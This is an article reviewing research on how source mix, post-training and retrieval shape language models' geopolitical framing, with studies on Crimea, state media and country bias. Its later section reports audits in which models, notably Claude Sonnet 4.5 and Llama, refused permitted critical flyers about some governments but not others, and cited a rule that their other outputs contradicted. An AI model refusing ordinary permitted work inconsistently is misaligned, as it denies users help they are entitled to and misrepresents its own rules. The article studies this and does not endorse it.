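# How training text and web search results shape the geopolitical framing of language models

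## What pro-Western framing means and how sources reach a model

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They learn to do this from very large collections of web pages, mostly in English, and many of the chatbots built on them also search the web before they answer. A model's source mix is the share of all this text that comes from each outlet, country and language. Researchers disagree about whether the mix leads models to describe world affairs from a Western point of view, and part of the disagreement is over what such a point of view would look like in a model's answers.

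Coverage of Crimea shows how framing can differ between sources. Russian forces took control of the Ukrainian peninsula in early 2014, and Moscow declared it part of Russia after a referendum that March. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gathered 118 million articles by state-controlled media and used language models to condense the Russian and Ukrainian coverage into single statements. One model-written statement from the Russian side reads "The Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia in March." A Ukrainian counterpart, also model-written, reads "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula in early 2014." State-controlled media are outlets whose editorial line a government controls, so the term excludes the BBC, which is publicly funded but makes its own editorial decisions.

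The two sentences agree about the place and the date but differ in framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that writers who frame an event select certain aspects of it and make them "more salient" (more noticeable or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. The verb "annexed" alone supplies most of such an account by identifying Russia as the agent, implying a wrong and hinting at a remedy, namely giving the territory back. "Rejoined" implies an earlier unity and leaves nothing to remedy. Scholars share no single definition of framing, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, but Entman's is useful because readers can check a text against it by looking at keywords, stock phrases, the choice of sources and what the writer left out.

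A frame can influence people's choices without any false statement. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same option was worded as "400 people will die".

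Pro-Western framing is wording, emphasis or choice of facts that treats the positions of the United States and its allies as the neutral starting point. Framing can fit this definition whether or not those positions are correct. For example, "annexed" may be both the usual Western word and the accurate one.

A model can treat countries differently in four ways, and Li and colleagues' material illustrates the first three. First, it can state different facts. Russian accounts of a November 2018 clash in the Kerch Strait say that Ukrainian boats illegally crossed Russia's maritime border, while Ukrainian accounts say that Russian ships fired on and seized three vessels sailing from Odesa to Mariupol. Second, it can choose different words for an agreed fact, such as "rejoined" or "annexed". Third, it can emphasize different things. Russian-language coverage of the bridge to Crimea focuses on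 construction milestones and economic benefits, while Ukrainian-language coverage focuses on damage to archaeology and shipping, though every sentence in both might be true. Fourth, it can refuse a request about one government but grant the same request about another. Refusal is not framing in Entman's sense, and developers largely teach it on purpose, so the mix of sources is a poor first explanation for it.

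### What "Western" covers

"Western" here means the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union, and close allies elsewhere such as Japan and Australia. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) similarly lists Japan, the United States, France, Australia and Canada as Western-aligned. Some countries are harder to classify. Hungary belongs to the EU and NATO, yet all the Hungarian state-media pages in Li and colleagues' English collection come from outlets they class as state-controlled.

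These governments also disagree with one another, even about Crimea. TRT World's *Trump’s ‘final offer’ to end Russo-Ukraine war, explained* describes a reported American peace plan under which Washington would formally recognise the peninsula as Russian. The idea was apparently still under consideration in November 2025, when Censor.NET's *US ready to recognise Russia’s control over occupied Ukrainian territories* (2025) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the White House would probably go ahead despite the concerns of Ukraine's European allies. American and European positions still differed a year later. Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz: "A Yalta format will not bring peace". (At Yalta in 1945 the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Europe's post-war order among themselves.)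 The next day Meduza's *European official fears Ukraine may have to make major concessions* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that American negotiators wanted a deal by early January 2027. A model's use of "annexed" is therefore consistent with Kyiv's position and long-standing American policy, but perhaps not with the current White House's position.

The dispute over Greenland, a Danish territory that President Trump has said he wants, divides the West even more sharply. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) raises the possibility that most English-language coverage of Greenland reflects American strategic framing. If so, a model trained on that coverage would absorb the framing and favour one Western government over another. Models do not seem to treat the West as a bloc either. In the tests of *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*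 (2026), they generally rated Western industrialised countries well. But when the question concerned breaches of international law, they rated major powers lower, whether Western or not, and favoured smaller Western-aligned places such as Ukraine and Taiwan.

Western newspapers also criticise their own governments, often harshly, and a model trained on them learns that criticism too. How much this counts against a Western frame depends on what the critics leave unquestioned. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Newspapers gave substantial coverage to the dispute over whether to go to war immediately or rely on sanctions first, with war likely later. Hardly anyone in the political elite argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so by ordinary journalistic standards that view was not news. A model trained on those papers could reproduce all their criticism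 of the president and still present war and sanctions as the only remedies.

### From web page to answer

The route from a newspaper's website to a chatbot's answer has five stages, and the source mix can change at each.

Collecting training text begins with crawling, in which automated programs visit web pages and save copies. Many developers build their training collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Its contents depend on who publishes on the open web and who allows crawling. State media are usually free to read, while a newspaper may put its articles behind a paywall or opt out of crawling. Li and colleagues found that in 2024 such opt-outs cut the number of pages from independent state-funded outlets several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Broadcasters that work mainly through radio and television, such as India's state media,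 barely appear in the archive.

Developers then use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, to discard pages that look like spam, duplicates or poor writing. They also decide what counts as a duplicate, which affects how often an article appears in the training text. FineWeb, the public collection from which Li and colleagues drew their articles, removes repeats within each crawl but not between crawls, because its builders found that models performed worse when repeats between crawls were removed too. An article that stays online for years therefore enters the collection several times. The English part of the state-media dataset contains 79 million articles but only 21 million distinct web addresses, so the average article appears almost four times.

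Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then turns the surviving text into a model that can continue any passage. Developers also choose how much of each language and collection to include at this stage. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish these proportions, so researchers examine open collections such as FineWeb and infer what a model was trained on from its output. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, which is news text that the state scripts or curates, including copies that appear elsewhere. This suggests that the models' training data included such text.

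A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then uses example answers and people's ratings of answers to teach it to answer them and when to hedge or decline. The people who write the examples, and the instructions they follow, are in effect another source, which counts of web pages do not include.

The last stage, which many chatbots now include, is retrieval, which means fetching documents when the user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. A search-augmented assistant, which searches the web and cites pages in its answer, may rely on a few articles published after its training ended. The mix of sources depends on the search engine's ranking and on which publishers allow access, and it can differ a good deal from the mix in the training text.

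### Why common wording comes back out

During pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training text contains 100 passages that begin "In 2014 Russia", and that 80 continue with "annexed" and 20 with "regained". If the model gives "annexed" a probability of q and "regained" the rest, its average penalty is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). The penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.64 at q = 0.95, and 0.50 at q = 0.8, which is the lowest possible value. The model therefore does best when it matches the proportions in its text. The penalty does not depend on which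 word is fairer, or on whether the 80 passages came from 80 newspapers or from one news agency that 80 websites copied.

The way a program chooses words can make the majority wording even more common. If "annexed" has a probability of 80%, a program that draws words at random according to their probabilities will write it in about 80 answers out of 100, but one that always chooses the most likely word will write it in all 100.

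However, the proportions that matter are those in passages resembling the prompt, not those in the whole collection. A question in Russian resembles Russian pages. An English question that uses Moscow's vocabulary, such as "reunification" for Crimea, also resembles them, though less closely. The same model should therefore shift its position with the language of the question, and in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that it does. He had three current commercial models rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten worded from each side, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to +100 (full agreement with the Russian side), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. *We're Cooked!* (2026)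 cites a similar finding from domestic politics, that GPT models gave more conservative answers in the languages of more conservative societies.

Frequency within a language cannot fully explain the results, because all 112 averages, including those for Russian, fall on Ukraine's side. One possibility is that models carry over to other languages what they learned from English text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework* found that its country ratings stayed stable across prompt languages, which it takes as a sign that English-dominated training data anchors the answers in every language. But not all English text is Western. On most Crimea topics in Li and colleagues' English sample, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the extracted statements, because Russia's state media publish much more in English than Ukraine's. If state media alone determined the framing, English answers should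 say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia. Either the rest of the English web or something later in training outweighs the Russian outlets.

### The causal claim

The pro-Western account depends on three claims all being true: the source mix leans Western, a model trained on that mix absorbs the lean, and the lean survives post-training and retrieval into the answers people read.

Whether a mix of sources leans Western depends on the baseline. Western pages may be overrepresented relative to the West's share of the world's population but not relative to its share of what the world publishes online. Page counts also measure framing only indirectly, since a London newspaper may quote the Russian foreign minister at length.

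The best evidence so far that models absorb framing from training text concerns China. When Waight and colleagues gave an open model additional pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This shows that absorption can happen, at least when the added text is concentrated and one-sided. The ordinary mix of Western newspapers, which disagree with one another, may not have a comparable effect. Chupilkin suggests that competing wartime narratives could also reach a model's answers through training text, but says he has not traced any narrative along that route.

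Bladon and Bent dispute this link. They compared seven openly available models before and after post-training, asking each which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident. They judged six of the seven to be close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved towards the side of the developer's own country or region. If that is right, a Western slant in a finished chatbot may come more from the developer's post-training than from the pre-training text, and a slanted answer alone is weak evidence about the mix of sources.

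Their result is more compatible with the chain than the paper's title suggests. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss leanings that a model would show in free prose. Choosing between two countries also does not test whether the model writes "annexed" or "rejoined". On the English questions, all six of those "close to neutral" models were slightly unfavourable to China, the furthest from neutral at odds of about two to one.

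## Four views of what the sources do

There are four competing views of what the source mix does to a model's answers. Bladon and Bent argue that the mix matters less than the developers' own choices (the developer view). Other researchers, and some governments, believe that it makes models pro-Western (the Western-sources view). A newer argument is that the mix increasingly carries the narratives of authoritarian governments (the state-media view). Finally, the apparent Western lean may be only a preference for outlets with better records of accuracy (the accuracy view).

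### The Western-sources view

The complaint behind this view predates language models. In the 1970s, developing countries objected that international news moved in what Carlsson, who studied the dispute, calls virtually a "one-way flow". Much of their anger was at the big wire services, whose stories newspapers around the world reprint. McPhail (1981), in *Electronic Colonialism*, names four, all Western: Associated Press, United Press International, Agence France-Presse and Reuters.

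*Many Voices, One World* (1980), usually called the MacBride report, took up these complaints. A sixteen-member commission led by the Irish politician Seán MacBride wrote it for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The report called for an end to imbalances in the flow of information and urged developing countries to build strong national news agencies. Two of its arguments have returned in the debate about language models. One is that a language embodies its speakers' cultural experience, so every language needs developing for modern communication. The other is that a few rich countries and transnational corporations had acquired a virtual monopoly of communications technology.

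An imbalance of this kind would explain why Western news is plentiful, but not why it should favour Western governments. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky (1988) proposed a "propaganda model" to explain why a private press without formal censorship can still promote its own government's views. They describe five filters that news must pass through: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertising, reliance on official sources and approved experts, organised complaints from powerful people ("flak"), and anticommunism.

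The filter that matters most for language models is the reliance on official sources. Newspapers need a steady supply of material at low cost, and government departments provide it. Officials are also credible "by their status and prestige", so reporters spend less time checking what they say. Herman and Chomsky report that around 1980 the US Air Force issued about 45,000 news releases a year, excluding those sent to servicemen's hometowns, while two of the largest non-profit critics of the Pentagon issued about 300 between them. In effect, large bureaucracies subsidise the press and get privileged access in return. This can happen even when journalists are honest. When the US government claimed in November 1984 that MiG fighter aircraft were being shipped to Nicaragua, reporters weighed the claim's news value but, according to Herman and Chomsky, did not ask whether the government was using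 it to divert attention.

Applied to language models, the argument has four steps:

1. Most training text is in English and comes from the West. *Alignment Debt*, discussed below, infers this from the last commercial model whose makers disclosed its training mix.
2. Much of the news in that text treats Western officials and experts as the natural people to quote.
3. Wikipedia's editors and search engines prefer the same well-known newspapers, which gives their wording more weight.
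4. A model that learns to predict this text picks up its habits, and nothing in the text labels them as Western.

*Alignment Debt* (2025) adds that Wikipedia's articles about places are heavily concentrated on North America and Western Europe, and that training collections reflect who publishes online rather than the full range of human knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that such imbalances give models a "Western-centric internal world model", so that they accurately recall people and events prominent in rich countries but omit or invent the equivalents elsewhere.

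The fourth view is the hardest to test. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) argue that language models' biases lie in the structure of the stories they write, below the level of obvious error or open prejudice, though their examples concern race and gender more than foreign policy. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) scored two models for Orientalist discourse, roughly the habit of describing the Middle East through Western assumptions. Falcon, which developers in Abu Dhabi built with Arabic text in its training data, scored higher than the other model in every category. It is also the smaller model, and the paper rightly does not attribute the difference to the Arabic text. Both models scored near the maximum on one measure, which the paper explains by saying that Western frameworks act as "unmarked universals" in the material the models share, and that Arabic writing has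 itself absorbed them. This may be right, but the comparison did not measure what the Arabic text contained, and the explanation would fit a high score from either a Western or an Arab model, so it needs a different test.

Governments make a blunter version of the case. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023) quotes the Russian president's complaint that many systems "are trained on Western data for the Western market". In the same speech, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin aims to step up AI to fight 'dangerous' Western monopoly*, he described a machine that solves its task "using only English-language data". This exaggerates, since the large web collections contain a good deal of Russian. UNITED24 Media's *Russia bets on sovereign AI to guard culture from Western digital influence* reports that he has also called for "sovereign" models that rest on Russia's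 own culture, language and traditional values. The call resembles the MacBride commission's plea for self-reliance, though it comes from a government that tightly controls its own press. During the earlier dispute, Index on Censorship, a British magazine that campaigns for free expression, noted that the governments that complained loudest about the West's monopoly of world news often had a near-monopoly at home. Such governments' motives are a reason to rely on researchers' evidence rather than on speeches, though they do not make the complaint false.

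### The state-media view

Waight and colleagues start from the economics of publishing. Developers need huge amounts of text and prefer text that is easy to get, which favours free state media over paywalled newspapers. Independent newspapers have lost much of their income, and some, such as the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies for using their work without payment. State outlets do not face the same financial pressure and want as many readers as possible. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) warns that AI is disrupting the economics of news production. If that continues, independent publishers may publish less or restrict access to more of their work, which would increase state media's share of freely available text.

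Besides producing a large quantity of text, a government that controls the press can have hundreds of outlets print the same phrases, and it can remove articles that contradict them. Waight and colleagues compare the combined effect to data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a training collection to change a model's behaviour, although here the effect need not be intentional. One of the researchers told Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's public affairs school, that state wording spreads through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment. A developer who blocked every official Chinese news site would still collect much of it. The model then repeats the wording without naming its source, which the researchers call laundering.

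The researchers expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a critical mass of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. None of these conditions requires authoritarianism, and they say that companies, interest groups and churches could have the same kind of influence. In a small additional study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, they found signs that public health authorities already do.

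They also believe that the influence so far has been unintentional. But Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, as saying that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tune their pages for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for traces of such material in a large Meta model by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, extends the argument about free state media and paywalled or blocked independent media to the pages that chatbots cite.

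Waight and colleagues measure how favourable an answer in a language such as Chinese is compared with an answer to the same question in English. They report that their cross-country pattern also holds with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, which makes the finding more robust. But the view is limited because a relative measure cannot show which answer is neutral. Someone who believes that English answers are unfairly hard on Beijing could accept all of these comparisons.

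### The developer view

Companies that draw on much the same public web text produce chatbots with different politics. If the text were the main cause, models trained on the same text should have similar politics whatever the developer's nationality. Bladon and Bent's best example is Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. On their test, it was close to neutral after pretraining and strongly favoured China only after Alibaba's post-training. They describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese, so if that text simply determined the model's politics, Qwen should have favoured China from the start.

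Developers can also change a model's answers without changing its training text, and faster than a shift in news coverage could. Many chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Companies also set policies on which requests to refuse. Waight and colleagues, who offer a different explanation themselves, cite the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic.

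Developers' influence does not always favour their home countries. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that models from all three families it tested gave neutral answers more often after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. The paper suggests that developers may be encouraging neutrality. *We're Cooked!* puts the developer view more strongly, saying that leading models "reflect the ideology of their creators".

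Still, post-training may hide what a model learned from its training text rather than replace it. DFRLab chose a model without post-training for its experiment because it believes the later stage obscures a model's raw behaviour. The line between sources and developers is also less sharp than the argument implies, since developers select the training text too. Some patterns fit more than one explanation. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that leading American and Chinese models were less willing to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Cautious company policies or a shortage of critical text from those countries could explain this. As AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* points out, the Board says that it "cannot determine the causes".

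### The accuracy view

On the accuracy view, a model might rely on Reuters more readily than on a state news agency because of differences in accuracy, without any geopolitical cause. Outlets differ in how often they make errors and whether they correct them. Reporters are more likely to expose official falsehoods in countries where officials cannot jail them for it, and many of those countries are Western. Any filter, rating or ranking that rewards accuracy will therefore favor many Western outlets, even if its designers never considered nationality.

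Elie Abel, the American member of MacBride's commission, made an early version of this argument in a comment that the commission's report prints alongside its criticism of commercial media. He wrote that courageous investigative journalism needs independent media that rely on "acceptance in the marketplace, rather than the favors of political leaders". Index on Censorship counted barely twenty states with a press that could be called free.

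AI researchers tend to assume, rather than argue, that models should favour more reliable sources. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), the report of a roundtable, lists directing models towards "more trusted sources" as one way to reduce false statements. *The SMeL Test* (2025) treats this preference as a skill, media literacy. It gives a model two sources, for example an article from Reuters, the *New York Times* or Encyclopaedia Britannica and a post from the discussion site Reddit, and checks whether the less reliable one influences the model's summary. None of the models tested could keep the unreliable source out entirely, even when told to ignore it. If models are this poor at weighing sources, any preference for accurate outlets probably comes mostly from filters, search rankings and the people who design them.

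This raises the question of who judges accuracy and by what standard. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) warns that systems that use language models to score news quality may build in "culturally specific evaluative baselines". Herman and Chomsky would add that official claims look reliable partly because reporters so rarely check them. Accurate reports can also frame the same event differently, as the coverage of the Crimean bridge shows.

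### Which views can be true together

The Western-sources and state-media views describe much the same mechanism, although they sound like opposites. Herman and Chomsky describe the Pentagon making news cheap for reporters, while Waight and colleagues describe a government making text cheap for developers. Both accounts also describe flooding. Herman and Chomsky, for example, recall that American officials in the First World War found they could control the news by filling its channels with "facts".

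Both views can therefore be true of one model in different languages. English has many competing publishers in many countries, while most online text in Turkmen may come from a single state's media. A model could adopt the framing of Western newspapers when asked in English and that of the Turkmen government when asked in Turkmen. However, the extent of this division between languages is disputed. If *Computational Orientalism* is right that Western frameworks have spread into Arabic writing, a Western lean should also appear in languages other than English.

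The developer view conflicts with the other explanations only in its strong form, that the source mix hardly matters. A weaker form can reinforce them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that models tuned on human ratings favour the opinions of educated people in rich Western democracies, so an American company's post-training may push a model in the same direction as its English training text. A Chinese company's post-training may likewise reinforce the influence of state media in its Chinese training text, though Qwen's near-neutral start suggests that the text does not always have much effect.

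One can also accept much of the accuracy view and still believe that models lean Western. A model may be right to rely on Reuters for the number of ships Russia seized, but it may also reproduce Reuters' judgment about which governments deserve to be quoted. The two views actually conflict when a non-Western outlet has an equally good record and models give it less weight.

### Where the views part

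The evidence bears on these disagreements at eight points:

- **What do models say about Western and rival governments?** The Western-sources view predicts a similar lean in most companies' models, at least in English. The developer view predicts that the lean will vary with the company.
- **Which countries' outlets are in the training text?** Both explanations that rest on the source mix need their outlets to make up a substantial share of the news in the relevant language.
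- **Do quality filters favour some countries' outlets?** A filter that removes badly written pages might discard small local newspapers and keep a polished state news agency.
- **Do Wikipedia's ratings of news sources follow accuracy or nationality?** This matters both for what its articles contain and for anyone who uses the ratings as a guide to reliability.
- **Does changing the training text change the answers?** If the change also survives post-training, the strong form of the developer view is wrong.
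- **Which outlets do search-augmented assistants cite?** Paywalls and blocked crawlers could favour state media here even if Western newspapers dominate the training text.
- **Do the retrieved sources change the answer?** An assistant may cite a state outlet for a date and keep its own framing, or adopt the outlet's wording as well.
- **Is a preference for Western outlets bias or accuracy?** Counting citations cannot settle this. It takes a comparison between Western and non-Western outlets with similar records.

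## What models say about Western and rival governments, and how far developers' choices explain it

Whether language models favour Western governments depends heavily on the task. In one recent test, a Russian company's model usually preferred the American account of disputes with the Soviet Union. In another, several leading models wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles but often refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. A general pro-Western default would not produce both results, so the results of each task need to be examined separately before their causes.

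### Judging accounts, people and policies

The clearest evidence of a pro-Western default comes from Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They collected 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, mainly from conflicts between the 18th and early 21st centuries. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two short statements, one from each country's point of view, without labelling which was which. The model then had to pick the correct statement, or answer that both were equally correct or both misleading. On the 14 events between the United States and China, the four models answered as follows:

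| Model (developer) | American account | Chinese account | Equally correct | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Sberbank, Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba, China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

GigaChat also chose the American account of the Cold War over the Soviet one in 64 percent of its answers, although its developer, Sberbank, had no obvious reason to train it to do so. This fits the Western-sources view, which predicts that a model will adopt the point of view of the available training text whether or not its developer wants it to.

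However, the test cannot distinguish a preference for American accounts from a preference for better-supported ones. The team worked mainly from Wikipedia, drafted some of the statements with other language models and labelled everything itself. If the American statements were on average more accurate, or just more carefully worded, a model with no geopolitical leaning would still choose them more often. The sample is also small. GPT-4o-mini's 81 percent represents 34 of 42 answers, and the 42 include only three for each event.

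A second experiment labelled each statement with the country it belonged to. GigaChat's choice of the American account fell from 71 to 14 percent, and its "equally correct" answers rose from 14 to 62 percent. GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American account fell only from 81 to 71 percent. GigaChat apparently favoured the American account when the statements were unlabelled but gave more neutral answers once the countries were named, so an audit that used only labelled statements would have missed its preference.

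In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages, without asking for a verdict. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice question is, and comes closer to measuring framing.

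American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. But this comparison changes both the developer and the language. Buyl and colleagues also subtract the average across regions before comparing regional scores, so the scores can show that Western models describe dissidents more favourably than Chinese models do, but not which description is slanted. The researchers chose this method because they doubt that a neutral position exists to measure from.

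Models' advice to governments is harder to interpret. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. A later version added China's DeepSeek V3. All eight models recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. This could be read as pro-Western, if the models treat Western force as a normal instrument of policy, or as anti-Western, if they expect Western governments to be more belligerent.

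These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. Audits from 2026 confirm that country names affect answers, but they do not show a consistent lean towards the West. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept a policy proposal the same and changed only which state endorsed it. The models' evaluations changed with the endorser, and Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly to Chinese and Russian endorsement of a security policy. This test isolates the effect of country labels better than the historical accounts do, because the proposal's quality cannot explain the difference.

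*PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between a user and a target in different countries. It found a lean on the US–China axis "against the US when it would lose power". It detected no net lean for China, though models were more resistant when China would take power from its own allies or from neutral countries. The lean against the US is compatible with the evidence that models rate major powers on both sides poorly for breaches of international law.

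Some of the measured favouritism may also come from the language models used as judges. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps two countries' roles in a hypothetical conflict and uses a language model to judge whether one country got better treatment. The judge found a favoured country in 69 percent of the main pairs, but also in 54 percent of the control pairs. Hiding the countries' names reduced the measured favouritism between Iran and Israel and between the two Koreas, but not between Serbia and Kosovo. *Poli-Bias* concludes that the results partly depend on the judge knowing which countries are involved. The same concern applies to the study by Buyl and colleagues, in which models graded their own descriptions.

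### Who gets a protest flyer

The Oversight Board ran a simpler test of whether models would help a user criticise a government at all. In March 2026 it gave seven requests in English to ten models from six companies. The requests covered ten countries. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Each request named one of four targets: a leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole. The Board ran every combination five times and collected 13,524 answers.

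Two of the seven requests were for critical material. One was for a flyer criticising the target, with the explanation that there was a protest in the country, and the other was for a satirical limerick. Models refused 14 percent of these requests for the permissive countries and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45 percent, according to The Insider's *ИИ реже критикует власти стран, где есть законы, ограничивающие свободу слова*, a Russian-language account of the study. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The study covered only ten countries, so this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27.

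The average hides large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material in eight of the ten:

| Model | Developer | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
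| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The pattern is clearest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote all five requested flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman or King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. In some refusals, it cited a general rule against making such material about any political leader "regardless of country", which its flyers against Trump contradict.

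If models simply protected Western governments from criticism, we would expect the opposite result. But this result does not show that models protect the West's rivals either. Turkey belongs to NATO, and Saudi Arabia and Thailand are long-standing American security partners. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even though Turkey was one of the five restrictive countries. Gemini refused all five requests about the king of Cambodia, who is not a major figure in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. When it refused requests about him or the Thai king, it almost always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch.

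Taiwan fits neither a division between the West and its rivals nor one between free and restrictive countries. It has robust protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for material criticising its authorities, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive countries. For Claude Opus 4.1 the rates were 82.5 and 47.5 percent. A local ban on criticism cannot explain this, because Taiwan does not enforce one. Perhaps the models have learned to treat anything about Taiwan's status as delicate, in which case the caution extends to criticism that Beijing would welcome. (For the Google and DeepSeek models, the report's Taiwan figures contradict its overall rates. They would fit if the two companies' labels had changed places.)

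### One model can lean both ways

The pattern changed when the Board asked for opinions. It posed three yes-or-no questions: whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. Models refused to answer 41 percent of these questions for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments.

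Meta's Llama 4 Maverick best shows why refusal and framing need separate measurements. It refused 30 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries, including all five for flyers against Xi, and none about the permissive ones. But whenever it answered the question about supporting a leader or institution in a restrictive country, it said no, nearly always citing human rights. Its refusals alone could therefore make it look deferential to Beijing. In rejecting support for the Chinese Communist Party, it cited censorship, the suppression of dissent, Xinjiang and Tibet, though it also credited the party with economic growth. It recommended supporting authorities in the United States, Britain, Chile and Taiwan, often citing civic duty or the democratic process.

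Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar split. It would not write a flyer against Xi, but only 3 percent (presumably one) of its 31 clear opinions on China's authorities were favourable. A government concerned about its image would object to this model more than one concerned about protests.

Even the opinions do not consistently favor one side. For all five restrictive countries, Llama answered that there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities, but also that the authorities did not deserve support. This is probably because a model can interpret "Are there good reasons to join the protest?" as a question about either the government's record or the danger to the protester. Across all ten models, 57 percent of the answers against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned "risk" in their rationale, compared with 12 percent for permissive countries. Advice not to protest in Riyadh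 is therefore weak evidence that a model favors the Saudi government.

These opinion results are less certain than the refusal results. Most of the answers came from models that rarely decline political questions, mainly Grok, Llama and the two DeepSeek models. The gap in support came mostly from Llama and Grok, and the gap in advice about protests mostly from Llama and DeepSeek.

### Protection or inattention

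Two explanations for the refusals recur in the Board's material. The first, which comes from the models themselves, is that refusals are meant to protect users who might face punishment. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that protest material could put individuals at risk, DeepSeek-V3 cited Saudi law and "significant safety risks", and Llama wrote that criticizing leaders could be illegal in countries including China.

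The wording of the request makes this more plausible. The Board sent its queries from Australia, where such flyers are legal, but the request placed the protest inside the country and did not say where the user was. A model could reasonably have assumed the user was in Bangkok. Models also generally refused to write flyers more often than limericks, as one would expect if the refusals were a response to the risks of street protests.

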